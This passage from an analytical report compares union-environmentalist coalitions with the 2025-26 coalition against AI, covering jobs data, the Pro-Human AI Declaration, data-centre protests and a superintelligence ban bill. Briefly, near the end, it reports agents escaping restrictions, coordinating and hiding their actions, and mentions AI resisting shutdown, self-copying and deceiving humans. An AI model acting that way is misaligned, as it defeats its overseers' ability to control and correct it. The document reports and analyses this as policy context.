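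### The BlueGreen Alliance and Keystone XL

*The Blue Green Alliance* (Geman 2009) reports that the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, launched a national alliance in 2006 "after years of work together". According to the labour historian Jeremy Brecher, the partners planned to ask presidential candidates for a 2 per cent cut in carbon emissions every year, a 2 per cent rise in manufacturing jobs, and trade laws with stronger labour and environmental standards. These demands gave each organisation something to offer its members.

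By August 2009 the alliance had six unions and two environmental groups. The unions included the Laborers' International Union, whose members do much of the heavy work on American building sites. That February its president, Terry O'Sullivan, complained of corporations that "hold a gun to our heads" and make workers choose between jobs and the earth, according to Laskow's *Labor Pains, Evergreen*. Common Dreams (2009) reported an estimate that the federal stimulus would include $80 billion for green jobs.

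The Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried oil from Canada's oil sands into the United States, split the alliance. In January 2012 President Obama refused it a permit. Six unions joined the Sierra Club and other environmental groups in supporting his decision, according to Common Dreams' *Dirty vs. Green Jobs* (2012). The Laborers left the alliance on 20 January.

The union gave reasons worth considering in its announcement (LIUNA 2012). Construction unemployment was 16 per cent, with 1.3 million people out of work, and the unions that opposed the pipeline had no jobs at stake. O'Sullivan also argued that Canada would develop the oil sands whether or not anyone built Keystone XL, so blocking it would cost jobs without helping the climate. The Laborers had supported climate legislation with tighter emissions limits than other unions or the Obama administration had backed. But Congress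 had failed to pass a climate bill and the stimulus money had run out, so the green jobs that had made the alliance attractive were not arriving.

Construction unions have often been the ones to leave coalitions with environmentalists, largely because of how their members earn a living. A steelworker or nurse has a continuing job that a particular environmental campaign may or may not threaten, but a pipeline labourer's job ends with the project, and the next project has to be ready. A just transition fund of Mazzocchi's kind, like the dockworkers' fund of 1960, would pay nothing to people not yet hired. Delays also hurt construction workers. Brent Booker, who succeeded O'Sullivan, told a Senate committee that lawsuits and stalled permits take food off members' tables, and in his 2025 testimony he blamed campaigners for causing the delays deliberately.

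The rest of the labour movement was divided. In 2013 the AFL-CIO's president, Richard Trumka, resisted pressure from the Laborers, the Electrical Workers and the Teamsters to endorse Keystone XL outright, while the Transit Workers strongly opposed it, according to LAWCHA (2013), a labour history association. Both sides had new reasons to resent each other for nine years, as Obama rejected the pipeline again in 2015, President Trump revived it in 2017, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office.

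### The Green New Deal letter

In February 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey proposed the Green New Deal, a resolution that called for a vast public programme to cut emissions and create jobs, and promised a just transition and union work. On 8 March the energy committee of the AFL-CIO (2019) sent them a hostile letter. The presidents of the Mine Workers and the Electrical Workers signed it, and it listed eight other labour organisations, including the Laborers and the federation of building trades unions.

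The Steelworkers were also on the list, thirteen years after founding the BlueGreen Alliance. A union can evidently belong to a coalition on clean manufacturing and still oppose its partners' larger plans.

In the letter, the unions accepted that "doing nothing is not an option" and asked for investment in solar, wind, nuclear power and carbon capture. They objected that the resolution said almost nothing specific about their members' jobs and made promises that were not "achievable or realistic". They also wanted lawmakers to involve them in the planning. These unions had never joined a coalition for the Green New Deal, and the committee did not speak for every AFL-CIO member, so the letter does not show that a coalition collapsed. The Kirkus review of *Clean Air and Good Jobs*, Todd Vachon's 2023 book on labour and climate, reports that nurses and communications workers tend to favour the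 transition while unions in extractive industries tend to oppose it.

Resistance can also come from people without a union. France planned to raise fuel tax in January 2019 by 6.5 cents a litre on diesel and 2.9 cents on petrol, partly to cut emissions. On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people protested in the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry, and many blocked roads and roundabouts. The tax fell hardest on people in small towns and outer suburbs who could not get to work without a car, and the government had offered them little in return. The government dropped the increase in December, but the protests went on for months with wider demands, including a higher minimum wage and referendums called by citizens.

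### What Germany paid to leave coal

Germany offered money first. In 2018 the government set up a commission of 28 members to plan the end of coal power. One of its co-chairs later told the NSW Parliament in Australia that it brought together industry, unions, campaign groups, scientists and local governments from the coal regions. In January 2019 they agreed on closure by 2038 at the latest, and the law that followed took effect in August 2020. The payments went to four groups:

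| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coal regions | Up to €40 billion by 2038 | Transport, research and new industries |
| Plant operators in the west | €2.6 billion | Early closure |
| Plant operators in the east | Up to €1.75 billion | Early closure, including lost profits and support for staff |
| Older coal workers | About €5 billion expected | An allowance until they can draw a pension |

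Germany's payments to coal companies and regions (Fortune, 2020) and its allowances for coal workers (idw research summary) come to roughly €49 billion, or about €1.5 million for each of the 32,800 coal workers counted in WRI's *Germany's "Coal Commission"*. Only about a tenth goes to the workers themselves. The allowance is for people who are at least 58 when they lose their jobs and lasts up to five years, according to Eurofound. About 20,000 employees were expected to qualify over the life of the scheme. By the end of October 2026, officials had approved 3,575 applications (Bundestag, *Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg*, 2026).

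The money secured an agreement that has lasted. The 2038 deadline has survived a pandemic, two national elections and the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Driven by markets, Germany's coal exit remains on track amid energy crisis* (2026). By the end of 2025, Germany had retired more than 14 gigawatts of coal plants, about a third of its total at the time of the deal. Environmentalists conceded on the date, since they thought 2038 far too late. The premiers of the eastern coal states won concessions on both the timetable and the money, and OSW's *Germany Bids Farewell to Coal* considers time and funding the key to acceptance in the mining regions.

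The money's effect on plant closures is less clear. Electricity from new onshore wind costs 4.3 to 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with at least 17.3 cents from hard coal, so many plants would probably have closed without it. Hauke Hermann of the Öko-Institut, a research institute that took part in the commission, thinks the market could end coal power as early as 2031.

An early end would undo part of the bargain with workers. A miner who is 50 in 2026 would qualify for the allowance at 62 if the mine closed in 2038, but not at 55 if it closed in 2031. The researchers cited by idw had already criticised the scheme as expensive and of no use to middle-aged employees. In November 2026 Left Party members of parliament asked whether the government would keep its promise to abandon no coal worker, and complained that it had missed both reviews the law required, in August 2022 and August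 2026 (Böttger, Wissler and colleagues, 2026, *Soziale Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg*). The delays are real, though the complaint comes from an opposition party. The energy crisis stopped the earlier review, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirtschaftsministerium* (2026) attributes the latest delay to slow planning of the gas plants that are to replace coal.

Governments find it harder to create jobs than to hand out money. Saxony-Anhalt is receiving more than €5 billion, yet many residents doubt it will create lasting work (Koch, *Can money transform a former coal-mining region in Germany?*, 2026). In Lusatia, on the Polish border, a battery project has been abandoned with €47.6 million of federal money unspent, according to the Bundestag's *Linke fragen nach Batterieprojekt* (2026).

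### Which conditions hold up

A shared local harm clearly helped unions and environmentalists cooperate in Fulton County, where tannery workers handled the chemicals that Fonda wanted out of the river. *Blue-Green Coalitions*, a study prompted by the joint protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999, likewise argues that groups concerned with health and with pollution in poor communities make better long-term partners for unions than groups that protect habitats. Pipeline builders and environmentalists had no such shared harm in the Keystone XL dispute, because climate change hurts pipeline builders no more than anyone else, and they would have earned wages from the pipeline. But German miners and environmentalists reached a deal without much shared local harm, so a government with enough money can apparently secure a deal without it.

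Long personal ties get coalitions started but have not been strong enough to hold them together. The Steelworkers and the Sierra Club had already worked together for years by 2006. O'Sullivan made a point of praising the BlueGreen Alliance's director and staff on the day he left.

The best-supported condition is that the joint demands should create work. This explains why the Laborers joined when stimulus money was coming and left when it had run out, and it also predicts what they did next. In June 2025, when Senate Republicans moved to cut clean-energy tax credits, Booker defended the credits because members' jobs depended on them. NABTU (2025), the building trades federation, said the bill was equivalent to cancelling more than 1,000 Keystone XL pipelines and put 1.75 million construction jobs at risk. Unions that had fought environmentalists over a pipeline now sided with them, though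 their view of pipelines had not changed. But the promise of work was not enough for the Green New Deal. Its many jobs would be in sectors still to be built, and members, who already had jobs in the old ones, were sceptical. Jacobin (2024), reviewing Vachon's book, calls that scepticism justified.

Partners can also agree not to campaign on what divides them, but this is harder for environmental groups than for unions. O'Sullivan blamed the alliance's members rather than the alliance itself, so he would not have been satisfied unless the Sierra Club itself had stayed quiet about Keystone XL. Obach points out that people belong to a union through their workplace but join an environmental group because of its values, and can leave as soon as it seems to betray them. He calls the result a "coalition contradiction", because a group needs a distinct cause to keep its supporters, but the more distinct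 the cause, the less the group shares with possible allies.

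## The coalition on AI in 2025 and 2026

The American coalition on AI is already broader than the BlueGreen Alliance was. It includes unions, churches, parents' groups, researchers who fear losing control of AI, and political figures as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. But the most visible protests about AI come from people who live near planned data centres. Construction unions, which fell out with environmentalists over a pipeline, again support construction.

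### Workers who were never hired

In November 2026 the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that pays for retraining. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). An employer can shrink an office without dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty when people retire or resign.

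The figure of 1.5 million assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. RAISE US has a stake in the subject, too, because its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*, Associated Press).

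Stronger evidence comes from the payroll firm ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed group and grew by about 10 per cent in the other. The exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). About half of that gap is missed growth, and the other half is a fall in employment.

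The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists report that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job loss across the whole economy. Young people have fallen furthest behind in jobs that rely on knowledge that can be taught from a textbook. Employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that depend on skills learned through practice.

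The three economists do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of it also began before generative AI was widely used.

Other studies find little or no effect on employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper for the investment firm Apollo, used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify occupations where AI is already common. It detected no change in employment across 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, but found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations where AI is common, with the lowest earners losing most.

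Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with changes in employment but hardly any in base pay. The two results may be partly compatible, because a study of whole occupations combines a few young workers with many experienced ones whose jobs have held up. That would not explain the disagreement over pay. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar damage to young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. A review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes research on AI and jobs as still at a very early stage.

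If the harm falls on hiring, organising is difficult. A graduate who never got a job in customer service cannot name the employer who would have hired them or prove that software was the reason. The young women who missed out on jobs as telephone operators in 1935 were in the same position. Experienced workers have workplaces and sometimes unions, but so far they have lost little. The people with a grievance therefore mostly lack the means to act on it. Universities may be an exception, since final-year students see one another every day, as the school strikers did.

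Public figures are also proposing remedies before any movement of the unemployed exists, as Washington did in the early 1960s. RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the gains from AI to pay for jobs in caregiving, education and public services, much as the 1966 commission wanted the government to be an employer of last resort.

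### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The coalition's common platform came from people worried about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published a short statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all mental work. It then helped organise a wider group to write a longer document. Members of the coalition drafted it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the institute's press release of 4 March, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

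*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out 33 principles. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They also want powerful systems to have an off-switch, and oppose designs that let a system copy itself, resist shutdown or improve itself without human direction.

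The principles on jobs are much vaguer. The preamble condemns a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decision-making roles. Of the 33 principles, the two that bear most directly on work are that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly and that decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support. Neither would entitle a worker who lost a job to anything specific, and no principle mentions wages, unions or collective bargaining.

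The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology centre of the largest American union federation, filled this gap with its own statement, which appears below the declaration. The statement supports the "spirit" of the principles and affirms the need for their five headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". It adds that work must be central to any debate about AI policy, and lists eight demands, beginning with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining. None of the demands concerns superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's press release names the Tech Institute as an organisational supporter, which is accurate but generous, because the statement does not endorse the ban on superintelligence.

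Other unions signed without such a reservation, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had already won limits on AI in its contracts. ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America. The individual signatories include Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. About 900 people and 313 organisations have signed.

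The declaration's range of signatories is impressive, but signing takes an organisation little effort. The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 also brought together people from several causes, and it never became more than a list of names. The declaration has more support, because the Future of Life Institute has at least 35 full-time staff and planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. This is the kind of outside money and staff that McCarthy and Zald say movements depend on. Readers of the declaration's website can also join a mailing list, which is more than the 1964 committee offered them, but a mailing list is a much looser form of organisation than a union branch.

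The institute also published polling to show that the principles are popular. Of 1,004 likely voters questioned online in March 2026, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe, and 80 per cent preferred strong human oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. The second question offered an easy choice, and the institute campaigns for strong human oversight. People who express support may also not act on it. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most of the people who promised to sign never did.

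### The assembly in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought its signatories and their allies to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. Several hundred people attended (Stan, *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*, 2026). Sanders raised both of the coalition's concerns. He warned that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs" and make it harder for young people to find work, and he asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Earlier that month, he and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill with the same two aims. Casar also spoke, under the slogan "End the AI Arms Race" (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026).

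Bannon agreed with Sanders that AI needed restraining but disagreed about how. He thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made computer chips, a hostile measure that would be hard to reconcile with a treaty. The day after the assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

The speakers were as mixed as the signatories. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios preview of the event, listed the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, a Catholic archbishop, two film actors and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, asked for laws protecting children. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' federation, wanted politicians to make safety "as important as innovation", and pointed to an agreement with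 Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. Garcia's and Weingarten's demands could both be met without limiting how capable AI becomes.

The assembly was a conference of a few hundred people, far smaller than even the shrunken climate strikes of 2026. It is better evidence of what leaders of different organisations will say on the same stage than of how many of their members would march.

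### Why data centres draw the protesters

Mills Rodrigo (2026) observes in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that local protests against data centres are the most visible opposition to AI. The United States has more than 4,000 data centres, and companies are building more. Neighbours complain about water, electricity bills, noise and air pollution, but rarely about losing a job to AI or losing control of it.

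A planned data centre gives opponents several things that campaigns against automation have lacked. Residents know the site and who will live beside it before building starts. The developer usually needs local permission, so councillors must vote on a set date. Opponents can organise around that date, as climate marchers did around United Nations summits.

Olson's free-rider problem is also weaker in a small town. Suppose that blocking a data centre is worth $2,000 to each of 500 households. If one more household at the council meeting raises the chance of a refusal by 2 percentage points, attending is worth $40 on average to that household, which may be enough to justify giving up an evening. A national law might also be worth $2,000 to each household, but a single household has practically no chance of affecting it, and so has almost no selfish reason to campaign for it.

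Neighbours of every party take part, because the noise affects them all. In early March, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area. According to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), 48 per cent were strongly opposed, 23 per cent somewhat opposed and 27 per cent in favour. Opposition to nuclear power plants was much lower.

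Opposition then seems to have grown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 61 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent in the survey that ended in March. Its March figure is far below Gallup's, probably because their questions differed, so the 12-point rise is more informative than either level. Opposition was highest among younger adults. But over the same four months, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent.

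In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters backed initiatives against data centres, which Mills Rodrigo calls evidence of real political momentum. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who campaigned on AI safety, lost a closely watched congressional primary that year in which it was the main issue. Other factors also affect a primary's result, but the contrast fits the polls and gives reason to doubt that votes against data centres are votes against superintelligence.

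Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to turn the local fights into a national demand. Their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced in March 2026, would pause construction until federal safeguards are in place (Arria, 2026, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*). The bill appeals to people worried about jobs or superintelligence because AI companies need computing power to train and run larger models. But supporting it would mean unions giving up construction work that their members are doing now.

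### Unions on both sides

Private spending on non-residential building, excluding data centres, was nearly 8 per cent lower in June 2026 than a year before. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has gained longer hours for its members and taken on hundreds of apprentices.

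The building trades' federation, NABTU, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 to train construction workers. In April it announced a labour agreement for building a campus in Michigan for OpenAI and the software company Oracle. These deals give its members work and the companies political help. Fortune (2026) reports that unions are a visible force against local opposition and hostile bills, and that they answer complaints about water and noise more bluntly than technology executives do. In October a group of building trades unions and businesses began to push for "common-sense" regulation of data centres, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*.

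The construction unions' position follows from how their members earn a living, as it did with Keystone XL. Todd Vachon, a Rutgers researcher who has written on labour and climate, told Bloomberg Law that when there is no construction, these workers are "basically on unemployment" (*Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*, 2026). The table lists the positions that unions or their leaders had taken by autumn 2026.

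| Union | On a data-centre moratorium | Concern or interest |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Supports the bill | Untested AI in hospitals, unsafe staffing, harm to public health |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wants a slowdown | Employers using AI to monitor or replace staff |
| Office and Professional Employees International Union | President wants unions to unite against data-centre construction | The technology that data centres make possible |
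| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support it | Wants safeguards; trains teachers with AI companies |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Asked members to lobby against bans | Jobs, apprenticeships and local growth |
| NABTU | Opposes it | Construction work and training partnerships |

Bloomberg Law reported in June that the flight attendants' union had not formally endorsed the bill, but Arria listed the union among the backers in August. The union may have endorsed it in between, or one of the two sources may be mistaken.

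The teachers' federation signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but it also has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to teach educators about AI. Weingarten stood beside Sanders on the day he called for the moratorium, then said that "we did not call for the moratorium", though the federation's affiliate for university professors does support it. These positions can be consistent, since teachers will have to deal with AI in their classrooms whatever Congress does, and a union can work with a company while asking the government to regulate it. But a federation that trains its members with money or help from AI companies has something to lose if the conflict with those companies becomes serious, as the dockworkers did once their employers were paying into the fund.

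The sharpest public exchange was between two union officials. In August Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of the electricians' Local 26, argued in The New York Times that people who want to keep streaming films and using chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union, replied in The Guardian in September that labour should unite against building them because of what they make possible. Both men were representing their members, Slaiman by defending jobs that exist and Turner by defending jobs that AI might take.

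### The federation's compromise

The AFL-CIO needed an AI policy that all 65 of its member unions could accept. Delegates to its June 2026 convention in Minneapolis easily passed one, *Resolution 7* (2026). In it, the federation accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of recklessly releasing dangerous technologies, calls unregulated AI a "clear and present danger" to safety, privacy and democracy, and demands a say for workers in "how and whether" AI is developed and deployed.

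The federation's demands are more moderate than its language. It wants every state to pass laws against harmful uses of AI at work, employers to bargain over new technology, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. It asks the companies to share responsibility for that safety net, an idea close to Mazzocchi's Superfund, but names no sum. The resolution contains no call for a pause in AI development and no mention of superintelligence.

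The federation sided with the building trades on data centres. It wants union labour to build, operate and maintain them in the United States, and wants their owners to pay a fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs. Those demands address many of the complaints that neighbours bring to council meetings, but the federation takes for granted that the data centres will be built. Chrissy Lynch, who leads its Massachusetts branch, was among the leaders who told Axios that they opposed the moratorium (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, thought the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet and discuss what AI was doing to each of their industries.

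The federation has handled differences among its members much as the BlueGreen Alliance tried to, by campaigning on what they share. Vachon expects this to be harder than it was with climate change because "the actual technology is the threat". Mills Rodrigo points out that the compromise limits what the labour movement can do about data centres. Most Americans oppose having one near their homes, and the movement has the staff and members to turn that opposition into a campaign, but it cannot do so without opposing some of its most powerful unions.

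Individual unions are freer to respond. AFSCME, the public employees' union, reported from its convention that delegates passed a resolution on data centres in August. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) opens with clauses on the huge volumes of water the buildings need and the burden on the utilities that supply it. Those utilities are often public, so the union's members work for them as well as use their water.

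### The three tests at the end of 2026

The declaration is nine months old, so the five-year test cannot be applied to it before March 2031. The data-centre protests are also too recent to judge, and they depend on a building boom that could end before then, which would leave opponents with no more council votes on new sites to attend.

The coalition has done best at recruiting. Parents, bishops and Republicans have joined a cause that belonged mainly to AI researchers and a few threatened trades. The film and television unions did not attract such broad support with their contracts. But most of the evidence consists of signatures, polls and votes, which don't require people to stay involved. The neighbours of data centres are also doubtful as outside recruits, because the buildings would harm them directly, and many might not object to an AI company that built in another county.

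There is only a hint so far of whether the coalition's demand would survive concessions. The weekend before the assembly, leaders of some of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, and Sanders, Bannon and Casar still asked for more. But a statement of support commits a company to much less than a contract or a law does, and Congress has not yet offered the coalition anything.

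The moratorium bill could present a harder case, because its sponsors want construction to stop only until federal safeguards exist. If Congress passed modest safeguards, Weingarten and others who want protections could reasonably declare victory, and the nurses might too. Neighbours might settle for cheaper electricity and a quieter cooling system. The people who signed the declaration to prevent superintelligence would still want to prevent it, but they would have fewer allies.

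## Where the two groups agree and where their interests diverge

If AI did what the people in charge of it intended, nobody could use it to make a weapon, and it took over nearly all paid work, campaigners against AI catastrophe would have what they asked for, but unions would not. Even if the government paid everyone a comfortable income, workers would have few jobs to bargain over, and strikes would do employers little harm.

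Suppose instead that every workplace has a fair contract on AI. Employers negotiate before they install a new system, and anyone who loses a job gets enough money to make up for it, while a few laboratories race to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Unions would have what they asked for, but people who fear catastrophe would be no safer, because the contracts bind the employers that use AI, not the laboratories that train it.

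So either group could get all it wanted while the other lost. But the contracts in the second future would last only while employers needed people, as film studios still need actors. An employer with access to a superintelligence would have little reason to renew them. Unions therefore have a selfish reason to oppose superintelligence, even if their members find extinction far-fetched. Catastrophic-risk advocates have no equally direct reason to care about contracts, unless they think that people whose work is no longer needed would soon lose political power too.

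### Six demands side by side

Between them, the two groups make six main demands. The opponents marked "likely" are an inference from who would bear the cost.

| Demand | What it does for jobs | What it does for catastrophic risk | Who opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Blocks the systems most able to replace people, but existing AI keeps spreading | Targets the risk directly, if other countries join in | President Trump, parts of the industry, some safety advocates |
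| Data-centre moratorium | Costs construction jobs now, may slow displacement later | Limits American computing power, though companies could build abroad | Construction unions, AI companies |
| Union consent to workplace AI | Strong protection for union members | Almost nothing | Employers |
| Taxes on AI or public shares in it | Income for displaced people, but no work | A tax on computing slows AI slightly, while public shares give voters a stake in its growth | AI companies and their investors (likely) |
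| Outside testing and liability | Little, except where unsafe tools affect staff | Catches some dangers before release | President Trump, some companies (likely) |
| Whistleblower protection | Protects anyone who reports an employer | Brings hidden dangers to light | Companies with secrets to keep (likely) |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026, eight days after the Pro-Human Assembly. It would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's text sets a higher bar, requiring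 a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

The bill would also pause work on systems that companies train with 10²⁵ or more operations (single additions or multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many, so the threshold would cover large companies but few universities. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

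Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, compares these prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and says companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built, and the United States would seek agreements to ban it worldwide.

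The bill's official summary includes no provision on jobs. The bill would still protect some jobs, because it would pause systems that match people across a broad range of mental tasks, which office workers have reason to fear. But Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and employers could keep adopting the ones already on sale. ADP payroll records show a gap in young people's employment that opened while companies were using those systems, so a pause on new ones would do little for a graduate who cannot find work today.

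Trump opposes such limits. The week the bill appeared, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

In *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the libertarian magazine Reason makes a different objection, that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. According to Roll Call, the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In their announcement, the sponsors cited an incident in July, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the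 internet without permission, coordinated to break the company's restrictions and tried to hide what they had done. If that counts as deceiving humans, Reason has a point. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, so it is unclear how strictly the bill would treat each trait. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

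Not everyone who worries about catastrophe supports the bill, either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long wanted a federal AI agency, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, which signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The declaration's prohibition is conditional, so a signatory can reject a permanent ban without contradicting it.

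Several people who build AI endorsed the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The Associated Press, in a report Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats have since gained seats, but Trump could still veto the bill.

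### Data centres and the building trades

Unlike the superintelligence bill, the data-centre moratorium bill mentions both groups' fears, often by quoting the same person on both. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quote Elon Musk saying that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and that AI is akin to "summoning the demon". They also quote Dario Amodei on the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and on the "almost unimaginable power" that AI will bring.

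According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would end only when Congress passed a law ensuring "the safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly lifted it. That wording is loose enough that a law on layoffs and retraining could satisfy it, even if AI laboratories stayed unregulated.

States have moved faster than Congress. New York's governor imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium in July 2026, and within weeks the Republican governor of Texas paused new grid connections until an audit was complete, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). An August poll cited in the article found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. State measures satisfy residents who object to the noise or the electricity bill,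 but they do much less about catastrophic risk, since a company that cannot build in New York can build in Ohio and train the same model there.

Construction unions would lose the most. An official of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that data centres take up at least 40 per cent of members' working hours, Fortune reported. For the electricians of Local 26 near Washington, the figure is at least half. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union has members on more than 90 per cent of American data-centre projects, according to its survey. Its president, Mark McManus, told Fortune that if the union refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". The Laborers had made the same argument for Keystone XL.

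McManus is probably right that one union's refusal would not stop construction, because contractors could hire other people. A federal moratorium would stop it no matter who they hired. His argument is a reason for his members not to give up the work alone, but it is not evidence that a law would fail.

Some unions judge AI only by its effect on their members, an approach that the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, calls "pure-and-simple" or business unionism. By that logic, electricians should support data centres and writers should oppose AI. The president of the flight attendants' union is among the labour movement's strongest critics of AI, though by the same logic flight attendants should not care. Employers' use of AI to monitor staff may be one reason. Another is the tradition that the institute calls social movement unionism, in which unions also campaign on wider issues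 such as human rights and climate change.

### Consent, taxes and public shares

Union consent to workplace AI divides the two groups less than the data-centre moratorium does, mainly because it matters little to one of them. The Economic Policy Institute argues that workers are best placed to judge how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. These protections don't affect which models a laboratory trains. Union agreements might do so if the laboratory's engineers had a union with a say over what the company released, but unions represent few people in computer occupations.

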